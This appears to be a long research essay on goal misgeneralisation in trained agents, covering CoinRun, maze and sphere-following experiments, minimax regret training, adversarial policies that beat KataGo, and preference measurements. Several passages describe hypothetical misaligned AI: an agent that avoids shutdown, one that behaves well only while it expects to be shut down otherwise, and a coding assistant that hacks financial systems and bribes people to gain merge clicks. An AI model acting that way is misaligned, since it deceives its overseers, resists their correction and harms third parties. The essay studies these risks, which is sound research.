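The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and its policy was to move right. In training, all three led to the same place. The critic learned from the reward and the policy learned with the critic's help, so an error could enter at either step. Langosco and colleagues call what the policy learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that a policy could pursue the wrong thing even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

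Talking about "the" goal of this agent is therefore misleading. Neither the critic nor the policy is clearly a learned objective, since the critic doesn't steer the agent after training and nobody has shown that the policy ranks outcomes. The policy is the better guide to what the agent will do, and "it moves right" is the best description so far. Moving the coin ruled out "it wants the coin", and the permeable wall ruled out "it wants to reach the wall". Other descriptions also fit both results, such as "it moves away from where it started".

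A critic that had learned a proxy would matter more in a program like AlphaZero, whose search uses the critic's estimates to choose moves.

### Why it matters whether there is an objective

None of these experiments settles whether the agents had learned objectives. Langosco and colleagues say that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". An agent can misgeneralise without having learned to search, and one that has learned to search could cause harm even with the right objective, by pursuing it in a bad way.

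*Goal Misgeneralization* uses an even broader definition, which requires the agent's behaviour to be consistent with some unintended goal but does not require the agent to represent that goal. In one case, the researchers gave a language model called Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities. In each, the computer asked for the missing values before answering. When the researchers then gave Gopher 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, but a habit copied from the examples explains the behaviour just as well.

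The term "goal misgeneralisation" covers both misplaced habits and wrong objectives. The two have looked alike in tests so far, but they should become easier to tell apart as the situation becomes less familiar and the agent becomes more skilled.

An agent with only habits can skilfully do the wrong thing while the features it responds to are present, but it should become incompetent once they disappear. If the CoinRun agent has only habits, it would probably play badly in a game where the screen didn't scroll to the right, and its goal misgeneralisation would become a capability failure. If agents have only habits, developers could hope to find the worst errors by testing modest variations on the training situations.

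An agent with a learned objective wouldn't get lost so easily, and a more skilled one would produce more of the wrong outcome. Langosco and colleagues therefore think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a capability failure, because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states".

*Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates this with a story about a future coding assistant. Its developers train it to write useful changes to software, but it learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button that accepts a change. At first, the best way to do that is to write good code. Later, when the assistant understands its own situation, it hacks into financial systems and bribes people to click. The paper calls the story quite implausible as written. The assistant was never rewarded for anything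 like bribery, so coding habits alone would not lead it there, but an assistant that aimed at clicks could find bribery by planning.

The contrast is not absolute, because habits can also do more damage as they improve. In another experiment from the same paper, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. The agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test. At first it chopped so clumsily that the forest stayed nearly full, and any improvement earned it more reward. Then it became good enough to clear almost all the trees, and for a long time it earned next to nothing, until it learned to spare them when they were scarce. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out for good. A habit of chopping any nearby tree would be enough to cause this, but an agent with only that habit couldn't find a new way to get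 wood once chopping stopped working.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that misgeneralisation will become dangerous in this way. He argues that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that misgeneralisation should become rarer and milder as training covers more situations, much as it does in people. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, and it explained why that would be a mistake. He adds that no known example of misgeneralisation is close to severe enough to cause a catastrophe.

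The 2 per cent result partly supports his point about breadth. The CoinRun agents had already trained on 100,000 varied levels, but that variety didn't help, because the levels varied in everything except the position of the coin. Developers have to vary the right thing, and they may not know what it is. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence, because it shows that the model understands the intended goal, and an agent can understand a goal without pursuing it.

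The early experiments provide little evidence about how often agents misgeneralise, because researchers designed most of those experiments to produce the effect. Brown and Young have since studied this more systematically, testing agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each.

### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

Training may produce a capable agent with the wrong goal if that goal and the intended one call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a version of this is possible, but does not give a probability.

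*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines what such an agent would probably do. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. It also includes many stranger ones, because a reward function can assign any values to situations that never came up in training.

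They then assume that the agent has learned a goal from this set, and that it was equally likely to learn any of them. The agent enters an unfamiliar situation in which one action shuts it down permanently, while other actions lead to places it can return to repeatedly.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay in one of three rooms for ever. It receives the reward for shutting down once, and the reward for a room at every step. With a discount γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. If the agent's goal assigns 8 to shutdown and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the rooms, the best room is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent chooses to shut down.

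If we swap the 8 with the 0.5, the first room becomes worth 80 and shutdown 0.5, so the agent avoids shutdown. Swapping the 8 with the reward of either other room has the same effect. Since no swap changes the reward in any training situation, all these goals are equally compatible with training. The four rewards can be distributed in 24 ways, and the agent shuts down only in the 6 that assign the 8 to shutdown, staying running in the other 18, or three-quarters.

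The general result has the same form. If the agent can reach *n* places that it could revisit often enough, then at least

*n*/(*n* + 1)

of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. "Often enough" means that its expected number of visits, with later visits discounted, is more than one. With 99 such places, the proportion is at least 99 per cent. A discount closer to 1 makes more places qualify.

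Krakovna and Kramar's result depends heavily on the assumptions they list. One is that no reward is negative. If the agent were penalised at every step it spent in any room, as it was at every step in the Sokoban experiments, the same calculation could favour shutdown. Another is that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any situation it met in training, which is a very large change.

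The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely fits the maze experiments badly. Outside the training mazes, a goal chosen at random could favour any square, including the bottom left corner. The trained agents went to the top right corner or, in the later study by Mini and colleagues, sometimes to the cheese. Training evidently favours goals connected with whatever accompanied reward. Such goals might also give an agent reason to stay running, because most goals take time to achieve. But this argument is close to Bostrom's older one about resources and survival, and the figure of *n*/(*n* + 1) no longer applies.

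Thorstad raises a related objection to the earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, on which this one builds. If the developers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave, the same way of counting goals would suggest that most agents would choose Dreamland, giving the developers an easy remedy. Someone might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting method that the original conclusion depended on.

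*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that when an agent has several goals, staying in operation may help with one of them without serving its goals as a whole. For example, an agent with drives towards both keys and chests might also have learned a drive to stop when told to, and continuing to operate after such an instruction would go against that drive.

The first assumption matters most for the dispute about self-play. If training leaves only local behaviour, the agent has no goal from the compatible set, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to avoid shutdown. The theorem therefore describes a danger that would follow if agents acquired lasting aims, but it can't support the view that they do.

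### Training for minimax regret

Researchers could solve the problem in CoinRun by randomising the coin's position because they already knew that the position mattered. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require developers to identify the proxy goal beforehand.

The method uses regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy for a level. If *V*(π; θ) is the expected score of policy π in level θ, its regret there is

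*G*(π; θ) = max_π′ *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the mixture Λ that makes it largest:

min_π max_Λ *G*(π; Λ)

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes and elsewhere in the rest. After training, it is never in the corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finding the cheese, however far away it is.

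| Policy | Average score in training | Average score afterwards | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Finds displaced cheese nine times in ten | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The worst policy, which always goes to the corner, has an average training score only 0.01 below the best. Real training stops a little short of perfection, so it could easily end with the corner policy. An adversary that chooses mazes to maximise regret would pick only those with displaced cheese, where the corner policy scores a full point below the best. Training on those mazes would quickly penalise it.

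Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly instead of the true goal. With scores running from 0 to 1, this can happen when training finds a policy whose average score is within ε of the best, and the levels that separate the proxy from the true goal make up no more than a share ε of the training mixture. They also prove that any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible scores within ε of the best on every mixture of the available levels.

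The second half holds because an agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, which makes the smallest possible maximum regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on the adversary's worst mixture of levels, and therefore on any other mixture.

The adversary has to choose mazes where the agent's regret is high, not just mazes where its score is low. If it looked only for low scores, it could choose mazes where walls cut off the cheese. The agent would learn nothing from these mazes because every policy scores zero in them. Regret is also zero for the same reason, so an adversary looking for high regret has no reason to choose them.

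To test the method, the researchers built three small gridworlds based on the games of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the agent's input contained six copies of the information about the dish to make it an easy proxy to learn. The third was a version of Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest.

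With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents misgeneralised in the first and third games unless the proxy and the true goal differed in at least about 10 per cent of the levels. In the dish game, 1 per cent was enough to prevent misgeneralisation. These thresholds suggest that the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun would not work in every game.

The researchers compared this with two ways of approximating the adversary. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The other also makes small random edits to those levels to produce similar ones. In the corner game, both prevented misgeneralisation when only 1 per cent of the original levels separated the goals. The editing method did best when the researchers gave it exact regret values. It then worked in all three games at every nonzero proportion they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

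Regret can rarely be calculated exactly, because that requires knowing the best possible score in each level. The practical substitute was the agent's own best score there. This substitute failed in Keys and Chests. With only three chests and ten keys, the agent seldom scored well by chance, so its best score was low and its estimated regret was small. The adversary therefore avoided the levels the agent needed, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

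The method also requires that the agent encounter the important levels. When the original mixture contained none, the method worked only if the random edits could create them. The reward in those levels must also be correct, but developers are most likely to misspecify rewards in unusual situations.

Even perfect adversarial training would guarantee only the agent's score in the levels that the adversary can build. An agent could achieve that score through a large set of good habits or by having the goal of reaching cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical agent that has a different goal but behaves well as long as it expects to be shut down otherwise. That agent would also have zero regret in every training level.

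Abdel Sadek and colleagues also describe their method as a zero-sum game, in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the levels. In chess self-play, the adversary is the opponent, who can choose only moves. The opponent can beat an agent that overvalues material by sacrificing a queen to give checkmate, so self-play should weaken that proxy. But the opponent can't set up a game in which checkmate loses, so self-play under the ordinary rules never separates the aim of winning from the aim of giving checkmate, however long it continues.

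## What agents do when opponents and partners are changed

An agent trained by self-play also encounters only some of the situations the rules allow, because its opponents always play much as it does. A new opponent can lead it into unfamiliar situations even if the board, pieces and scoring stay the same.

### A new opponent is a new environment

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, show how a fixed player becomes part of the other player's environment. Let *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*, *b*) be the probability that state *s*′ follows state *s* when the agent does *a* and the other player does *b*. If the other player has a fixed policy μ, the agent is in effect alone in a world where

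*T*_μ(*s*′|*s*, *a*) = Σ_b μ(*b*|*s*) · *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*, *b*)

Replacing the other player changes μ, and therefore the world the agent acts in, but leaves the rules *T* the same. Suppose a chess agent's training opponents accepted a certain sacrifice 99 times in 100. Against an opponent who always declines it, the sacrifice always leads to positions that followed it only one time in 100 during training.

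An agent's behavior is also harder to interpret when its opponent is changed than when a coin is moved. A new opponent changes both what the agent sees and which actions work, and it responds to the agent's mistakes, which can lead the agent into situations less and less like those in its training.

### Following the wrong guide

The clearest case of an agent keeping its skills when another player changed involves a scripted companion rather than self-play. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a simulated landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. In each episode, the agent had to visit the spheres in a randomly chosen circular order, earning +1 for entering the right sphere and −1 for a wrong one. It wasn't told the order, and with five spheres a random guess at the whole circuit would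 be right one time in 12, but it could often watch a bot that knew the order. The agent earned nothing for following the bot, although a separate part of the training made it predict where the bot was. The bot also disappeared at times, so remembering the route helped the agent earn more reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, researchers replaced the expert bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. This led to a large negative score, whereas acting randomly or doing nothing usually scores 0 or 1. With the original bot, the agent had done about as well as the expert. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure.

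The agent's inputs included the reward it had just received, so it had enough information to tell that something was wrong. It was evidently aiming for neither the correct order nor a high reward. This supports Turner's claim that agents need not learn to pursue reward.

In one of the original tests, a bot demonstrated a wrong route for half an episode and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe the agent's goal as "follow the red agent", meaning its companion, but "visit the spheres in the order shown" seems to fit better because the agent had nobody left to follow.

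Even this may overstate what the agent learned, because it could have memorised a path across the ground instead of an order of spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the bot disappears. If the agent then found new routes to the spheres in the demonstrated order, its aim would have persisted across situations, but if it walked the old path, it would have only a habit. They also found a "goal neuron" that is active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whether the reward is positive or negative. "Goal" here means a sphere, and the neuron's activity shows that the network represents being in one, but it doesn't show that the network ranks outcomes.

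The way the researchers trained the agent helps to explain why it trusted its companion so much. They measured its reliance on the expert with

CT = ½(*A*_full − *A*_solo)/*E* + ½(*A*_half − *A*_solo)/*E*

where *E* is the expert's score and the other terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores ½ + ¼ = 0.75. One that also remembers perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the expert scores about 0.

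In a small, flat world with four spheres, this measure rose to 0.75, approached 1, then fell back towards 0 while the agent's reward kept rising. The agent had learned to find the order by trial and error, and then completed the circuit more efficiently than the bot. In the main training run, the program made the tasks harder as the agent mastered them, which kept the measure at roughly 0.75 to 0.85, so the agent never became independent of the bot.

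Both runs used the same reward rule, but one produced an agent that worked things out for itself and the other produced an agent that relied on a guide. An agent from the end of the simpler run might have ignored the anti-expert, at least in a small world. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the same research, says this case arose "in the wild". No one coaxed the failure, but the researchers had worked hard to produce an agent that imitates. They had also trained it only with nearly perfect experts, and they propose adding unreliable ones so that it learns whom to follow.

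### Enemies that disappear

In another experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earned +1 for each apple and −1 whenever a monster caught it. Picking up a shield earned nothing, but a shielded agent destroyed the next monster it touched. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. They still gathered apples, but fewer than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, was enough to prevent the problem.

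Either a lasting aim or a habit could explain the hoarding, as with the agent that collected spare keys. The researchers also had this result in mind from the start. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the agents at first just ran away from the monsters, so the researchers made the monsters faster.

### Partners with different conventions

Two skilled agents can also fail together because each learned to cooperate with a different partner. In a simple card game, for example, one player could see a card and give only the hint "red" or "blue", and the other would have to play the card or discard it. "Red means play" and "red means discard" work equally well if both players use the same rule. In self-play both players are copies of one agent, so they can learn either rule and earn full reward. Agents from two separate training runs would agree only half the time. If good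 play depended on five such conventions, each learned independently, they would agree on all five one time in 32.

Hanabi is a real card game of this type, in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Bhoopchand and colleagues mention research on preparing Hanabi agents for unfamiliar partners by exploiting the game's symmetries. In the imagined game, swapping the two hints makes no real difference, so an agent trained to succeed however the hints are labelled can't rely on "red" meaning "play". Another remedy is to vary the partners an agent trains with. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe an agent for Overcooked, a game about cooking together, that trained with many self-play agents and their saved earlier versions. It then played well with people, but only on tasks it had met in training. Gleave and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lanctot and colleagues in which agents had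 adapted so closely to the agents they trained with that seemingly strong policies failed against new opponents.

When two partners fail to coordinate, the failure is weak evidence about whether either has a goal, because both may be aiming at a high joint score while misreading each other's hints. What they do after the first few failures would be more informative. An agent that has a memory and aims to score well has a reason to try a different interpretation, while an agent with fixed responses would repeat its mistake. But an agent that has only played with copies of itself has never needed to revise a convention, so it might have the aim and still be unable to adapt.

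### Opponents trained to confuse

Agents stop behaving competently against some new opponents. Gleave and colleagues studied simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's weights and trained a new blocker to beat it, in less than 3 per cent of the time steps used to train the runner. The new blocker never stands up but lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched.

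The researchers then "masked" the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting value. The masked runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, but the new blocker almost never beat it.

| | Ordinary blocker wins | New blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Masked runner | 78% | about 1% |

So the new blocker wins by affecting what the runner sees, not by getting in its way. The runner's internal activity also looked very different from when it faced ordinary opponents.

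These agents usually cope with opponents that behave oddly, but fail against opponents trained to exploit them. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games as blockers and as sumo wrestlers, though they won 30 to 50 per cent in a penalty shoot-out. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a similar pattern after changing the available moves instead of the opponent's play. In a family of small poker games, removing actions chosen by an adversary had 2.2 to 4.8 times the effect of removing actions at random, and the adversary's advantage grew with the size of the game.

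The attack did not work against every victim. In sumo, a wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversaries learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle its kneeling opponent in 88 per cent of games, but the adversaries did worse than ordinary opponents against two other victims.

After the runner was trained further, the win rate of the blocker that had beaten it fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had originally. The new blocker lay flat and tripped the runner instead of confusing it. When the runner's extra training included only the first blocker, the runner also forgot how to play against an ordinary one.

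### The attacks on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, so their weakness might have come from limited skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the weights.

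The researchers' first adversary beat KataGo's network, playing without search, in 99.9 per cent of games. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under KataGo's training rules, then passed too, which ended the game. After the researchers programmed KataGo not to pass too early, the next adversary lured it into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This worked even when KataGo searched far more positions per move than it needs to beat the best human players.

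| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

The adversary plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. For most of a game it loses, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research, its estimate can still be high many moves after its position has become hopeless.

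In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where such an attack was under way. KataGo soon became almost immune to the original adversary. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine rounds of training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule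 might fail for large groups.

| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attack | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The transformer's failure suggests that convolution isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it. They also found another kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. That attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

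The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. Stopping any particular attack took little computation, while finding new ones took 18 times as much as defending during the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but it had not worked as of the May 2024 network, the newest they tested.

### Whether a collapse counts against a goal

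The agent that followed the anti-expert plausibly had a coherent proxy goal, because it used its skills to reach one wrong sphere after another. The falling runner looks like a capability failure. KataGo's defeats are narrower capability failures, since it misjudges one large group but plays the rest of the board well.

Collapses like these are weak evidence that an agent has no objective, although people who expect only local behaviour did predict them. The complete KataGo program, like AlphaZero, steers towards winning because of its programmed search, yet it loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. Its confidence suggests that its estimates are at fault, because many of its moves would make sense if the ring of stones were safe. More search partly corrects the estimates, and KataGo then loses less often.

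The local view better explains KataGo's network. The network's judgement of which groups are safe seems to fit the shapes it met in training, and practice against one version of the attack didn't prepare it for others that human players find hardly any different. When faced with the passing trick, the network without search passed almost every time, although looking ahead to the end of the game, just two passes away, would show that passing loses. It seems to have learned when passing usually works, not whether it wins the game at hand.

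The runner has no programmed search, but the masking experiment is still useful because it left the weights unchanged. The masked runner nearly always beat the new blocker, so whatever takes it across the line must still have been in the network when it fell over. That could be a goal of reaching the line or just a well-practised way of running, and the collapse isn't evidence for one over the other.

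A failure is stronger evidence that an agent lacks a goal when the agent had the skill to do better and didn't use it. The agent that followed the anti-expert partly meets this condition. It could not complete the circuit without a guide, so it might have wanted to visit the spheres in the right order but been unable to find out what that order was. It could still have stopped following, because standing still requires no skill and would have kept its score around zero.

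## Whether learned aims survive training on a new task

The runner that practised against one unusual blocker forgot how to play against an ordinary one, so further training can erase a skill. It is harder to tell whether further training also erases aims, because most experiments on what agents keep from self-play measure only the agents' abilities.

### Wrestlers in the wind

Bansal and colleagues took a simulated humanoid that had learned sumo by self-play and put it alone in the ring. They set the inputs that normally described its opponent to zero. After 50 steps without wind, a gust hit the humanoid every 50 steps and weakened by a tenth at each step in between. A trial ended when the humanoid fell, left the ring or reached 500 steps. For comparison, the researchers tested a humanoid that had learned to walk with no opponent.

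| Force of each gust | Wrestler's average steps | Walker's average steps |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

OpenAI's summary exaggerates the difference by saying that the walkers fell over immediately. Even in the strongest wind, the walkers lasted about 45 steps after the calm period, compared with 73 for the wrestler.

Nobody retrained the wrestler, so the result shows how it behaved in a new situation, not after new training. There are at least three possible explanations for it. The wrestler may have good balance. It may be trying not to lose, since a wrestler loses if it falls or leaves the ring. Or it may still aim to stand because, early in training, it earned 5 points at every step for staying upright and lost 5 for failing to. When Bansal and colleagues never phased out these early rewards, the agents learned only to stand and move towards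 the centre. The wind test can't separate the explanations because it didn't make the wrestler choose between competing aims.

A more recent experiment used policies designed to separate skill from the pursuit of winning. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots in one-on-one games such as sumo and boxing. Each policy had two parts. The upper part observed the game and picked one of five or six skills every ten steps, and the lower part turned that skill into movements without information about the opponent. After training, the researchers removed the upper part and let people pick the skills with buttons. With no further training, people used the skills to steer robots through a maze and push a cube. The skills still worked without the part that had chosen them in order to win. Skills and aims may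 not be so easy to separate in an ordinary network, but the experiment shows why an agent's skills working on a new task is poor evidence that its aim has survived.

### Five tests for hide-and-seek agents

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues retrained agents that had first learned to play team hide-and-seek by self-play in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. The hiders learned to build forts from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away beforehand. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders began locking the boxes too.

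The researchers then gave the agents five single-agent tests. They compared the agents with networks that started from random weights and with "explorers", which had earlier earned reward for reaching rarely visited situations.

| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes went each way behind a wall | Slightly worse than the explorers |
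| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as the random networks, learned slightly more slowly |

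Baker and colleagues judged the differences "not drastic". The shelter result is the most surprising, because the hiders had spent much of their training building shelters. OpenAI wrote that the agents clearly had this skill in hide-and-seek but couldn't use it elsewhere after a small amount of retraining. The researchers think the agents' skills were entangled and therefore hard to adapt. Agents from the first phase of hide-and-seek, before any had used tools, did about as well on the two building tests as agents from later phases. On lock and return, by contrast, agents from the last phase did 20 per cent better than those from the first, which suggests their memory had improved.

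These tests measured how well the agents learned to earn a new reward, which is weak evidence of what they still aimed at. In the shelter test, an agent that still aimed to hide might get a low score because it built walls around itself instead of the cylinder, but an agent that had merely failed to adapt its building skill would also score low. None of the tests included seekers, so the agents had nobody to hide from.

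The researchers also reset the last layer of each network to random values before retraining. This broke part of the learned connection between the network's internal activity and its actions. An old aim could have survived in the earlier layers but no longer affected the agent's actions as before.

### One object, then another

Brown and Young measured agents' preferences directly. The agents moved around 8-by-8 mazes in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of being a wall. Each training maze contained one object, such as a red cross. An agent received +1 for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for every other move. The objects came in 12 combinations of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

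The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. They left out blue in the second stage because blue, like red, reaches the network through a single colour channel. The main analysis therefore covered 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total.

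After training, the researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects. They added an unfamiliar colour and two unfamiliar shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran 100 episodes with each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. The agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so they had never been rewarded for preferring one to the other. They could have acted erratically or looked for whatever they had trained on last.

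### Do the choices fit a single scale?

Brown and Young first asked whether an agent's choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. Their test gives each object a score *s* and assumes that the agent chooses A over B with probability

*P*(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

If the agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, which puts A's score about 1 point above B's. If it also chooses B over C 73 per cent of the time, A's score must be about 2 points above C's. Multiplying the odds gives 2.7 × 2.7 = 7.3 to 1, so the agent should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. If it usually chose C over A instead, its preferences would be circular, and no set of scores could describe them.

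For each agent, the researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every pair. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. It is an average over 298 agents, which include the 108 and others that trained with a second object present.

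The predicted proportions were off by about 9 percentage points on average. In the example, an error of that size would mean the agent chose A over C about 79 or 97 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 88.

So the agents didn't act erratically, and describing them as having preferences predicts their choices well. If a goal is just a description that predicts behavior, this is evidence that the agents have one, but it is weaker evidence that they learned an objective. A moth that flies to the brighter of two lamps would also pass the test, because brightness is a single scale, even though it might not compare the outcomes of flying to each.

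### What the second stage left behind

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature such as "blue" by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross.

The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. The researchers compared agents that had met a feature only in the first stage with agents trained identically except that another feature took its place. For example, one agent could begin with a blue cross and the other with a black cross before both trained on a red diamond. Agents that had begun with blue valued it much more than those that hadn't. The researchers needed this comparison because an agent might favour blue for reasons unrelated to its first goal, such as how its network processes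 colour.

An old preference could also keep a new one from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more in the second stage, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It already tended to go to red things, so it could earn reward in the second stage without learning much about crosses. Brown and Young note that some agents' performance didn't drop when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal learning "blocking".

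Shape usually had more influence than colour, and the cross had the most. Black had the least, perhaps because the walls were also black.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

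The ten numbers are the latent variables *w*, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A list φ describes an object by giving 1 for its colour and shape and 0 for everything else. The object's value is

*v* = φ · *Sw*

where *S* is a table of numbers that determines how readily agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of others.

The values determine the predicted preference. In a maze with objects *a* and *b*, the agent reaches *a* first with probability

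*P*(*a*) = e^(*v*_a)/(e^(*v*_a) + e^(*v*_b) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither object.

Next comes the update. In a training maze with only the goal *g*, the formula gives a probability *p* = e^(*v*_g)/(e^(*v*_g) + 1) of reaching it. Simulated training increases *p* plus a bonus for randomness, whose size τ represents how imperfectly real agents learn. Each step changes the latent variables by

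Δ*w* = (1 − τ*v*_g) · *p*(1 − *p*) · *S*ᵀφ_g

Whether a learned aim survives training on a new task depends on φ_g, the features of the current goal. Features of an earlier goal change only if the two goals share them or *S* links them.

The updates stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If training continues that long, its total effect is

*w*_new = *w*_old + [(1/τ − *v*_g)/‖*S*ᵀφ_g‖²] · *S*ᵀφ_g

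where *v*_g is the goal's value before the stage began. This is a projection. Many settings of *w* would give the new goal a value of 1/τ, and training moves *w* to the nearest of them. The next stage starts from there and does the same for its own goal.

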